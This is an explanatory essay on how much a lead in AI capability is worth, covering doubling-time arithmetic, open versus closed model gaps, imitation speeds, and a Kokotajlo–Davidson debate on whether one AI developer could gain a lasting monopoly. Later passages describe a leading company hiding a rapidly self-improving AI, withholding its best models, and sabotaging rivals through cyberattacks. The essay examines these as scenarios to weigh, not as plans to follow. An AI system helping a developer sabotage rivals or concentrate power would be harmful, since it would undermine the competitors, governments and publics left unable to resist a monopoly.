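Public comparisons leave out models that companies have built but not released. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Suppose a closed developer finishes a model in January and releases it in April. An open-weight developer finishes an equally good one in June and releases it in July. The release dates show a three-month gap, although the models were finished five months apart.

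The gap between public releases can also overstate the real gap. This would happen if the closed developer had released its model immediately and the open-weight developer had spent three months on safety tests before releasing its own. Nobody outside the companies knows when each model was finished.

This uncertainty would be greatest just when a lead mattered most. A company whose AI had begun to improve itself very quickly might release less and less of it. Its rivals would then compare their models with the company's old public one, and might believe they were catching up while falling behind.

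### What three months are worth

If capability doubles every d months, a three-month lead makes the leader 2^(3/d) times as capable as its follower.

| Time for capability to double | Value of a three-month lead | Value of a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 5.5 months | 1.5 times | 2.1 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 64 times |
| 1 week | about 8,000 times | about 67 million times |

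Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks closed models can complete with a 50% success rate doubles every 5.5 months, based on METR's measurements, Tom's Hardware reports. On the same data, open-weight models were 4.4 months behind, so the best closed models could handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. In cybersecurity, a study by the research firm Lyptus found that the doubling time and the gap were both 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Closed models could therefore handle cybersecurity tasks twice as long as open-weight models could.

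A model that can handle tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as useful, so these ratios are a loose guide to economic value. Weekly doubling also couldn't continue for long, because a year of it would multiply capability by about 4.5 quadrillion, and AI would almost certainly reach some limit before then. But the leader would be 8,000 times ahead after only 13 weeks.

The table assumes that the follower stays three months behind however fast progress becomes. If catching up sped up as much as everything else, the lead would stay the same when measured in doublings. Three months at today's pace is a little over half a doubling. With weekly doubling, the same lead would be about four days, and the leader would still be only 1.5 times as capable as the follower.

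History gives some support to this more hopeful assumption. World output grew by perhaps 1% a year in the nineteenth century, so it nearly quadrupled in the 130 years that an average country waited for spinning machines. At 3% a year, it grows by less than a fifth in the six years that countries waited for the internet. Waiting times therefore fell by a larger factor than growth rose. But people did both the inventing and the copying in that period, whereas a leader in AI could use it to invent while followers might still rely on people to copy.

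### Whether copying would speed up too

In a debate with Tom Davidson about Davidson's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out that people leak secrets, spy and reverse-engineer products at a human pace. If AI made China's technology advance at 100 times the normal speed, American engineers would still need about as long as they do now to buy a new Chinese product, work out how it was made and start making their own. By then the product would be obsolete. He also expected leaks to become rarer, because eventually only AIs would know the important secrets, and it would be easier to stop them from leaking than to stop a whole industry of employees.

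Davidson saw no reason why inventing should speed up more than copying. Imitators start with the finished product and other clues. If the economy grew 100 times as fast, goods and new techniques would also move between countries much faster.

Kokotajlo and Davidson were imagining different followers. Kokotajlo was thinking of a leader with superintelligent AI and followers who relied only on people. In Davidson's scenario, China was six months behind the United States, and European companies could use AI from both.

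In 1981 the economist Edwin Mansfield and two colleagues examined 48 new products and found that imitating one took about 70% as long as developing it. At that rate, a rival would take 14 months to copy a robot that took a company 20 months to develop. If AI then let the company develop robots 100 times as fast, each new one would take it six days.

| How much AI speeds up the rival's copying | Time to copy a robot | New robots the leader develops meanwhile |
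|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 14 months | 70 |
| 10 times | 6 weeks | 7 |
| 100 times | 4 days | fewer than 1 |

Kokotajlo thought that even a follower with AI would be too slow if it was six months behind. In the "AI 2027" scenario he helped write, a project six months behind has AI that still can't match the best human researchers when the leader's AI is making research 100 times as fast. Davidson accepted that in such a scenario, a six-month lead might be like having a thousand times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times as fast. He agreed that using Chinese AI might then not be enough for Germany to keep up.

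He thought followers could also recover because improvements in AI software would eventually slow down, and followers would then get AI about as good as the leader's. If building robots and factories still took many years after that, the followers would have time to catch up.

The leader's companies would also want foreign customers, as his essay had argued. If several American AI companies competed, German manufacturers could buy the best American AI and use it to copy American technology. A single AI company that also made all the new products would have good reason to prevent this. But if it instead sold AI to other American firms that owned the inventions, it would lose little by selling the same AI to their German imitators.

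Kokotajlo replied that the leading company would keep its best AI for itself and sell only the second-best. He also thought it would try to slow its rivals, because delaying them by a few months might mean it never had to share power. Davidson objected that cyberattacks are illegal and might be detected by their victims, that new laws take time, and that governments dislike private monopolies over critical technology. But he said Kokotajlo's strongest argument was that a monopoly might last years, perhaps through sabotage.

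| | For Kokotajlo to be right | For Davidson to be right |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the lead | One project is months ahead when AI is improving fastest | Rivals are close, or can buy equally good AI |
| Sales | The leader keeps its best AI for itself | Competition makes the leaders sell it abroad |
| Copying | Followers can't speed it up nearly as much as the leader speeds up invention | AI speeds up both by a similar amount |
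| Factories and robots | The leader builds more than half of the world's useful capacity before others have equally good AI | Building them takes years longer than the leader's advantage in AI lasts |
| Outside interference | Nobody stops the leader with force or an effective blockade | Governments or suppliers keep enough power to resist a monopoly |

The evidence up to late 2026 on the size of the lead and on sales fits Davidson's side of the table better. Several companies are close together in capability, and they sell powerful models to customers in many countries. They compete for those customers partly because they need money for chips and data centres. A company would have less reason to keep selling its AI if it could earn more by using the AI to design its own products, or if it no longer needed outside money.

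Physical production is harder to judge, because nobody has built an industry that runs without people. Kokotajlo thought there was a more than 5% but less than 50% chance that superintelligent AIs could design and build microscopic self-copying machines in under three months. Davidson agreed that the chance was above 5%. If the machines took a year to double in number, a six-month lead would end before they had doubled once.
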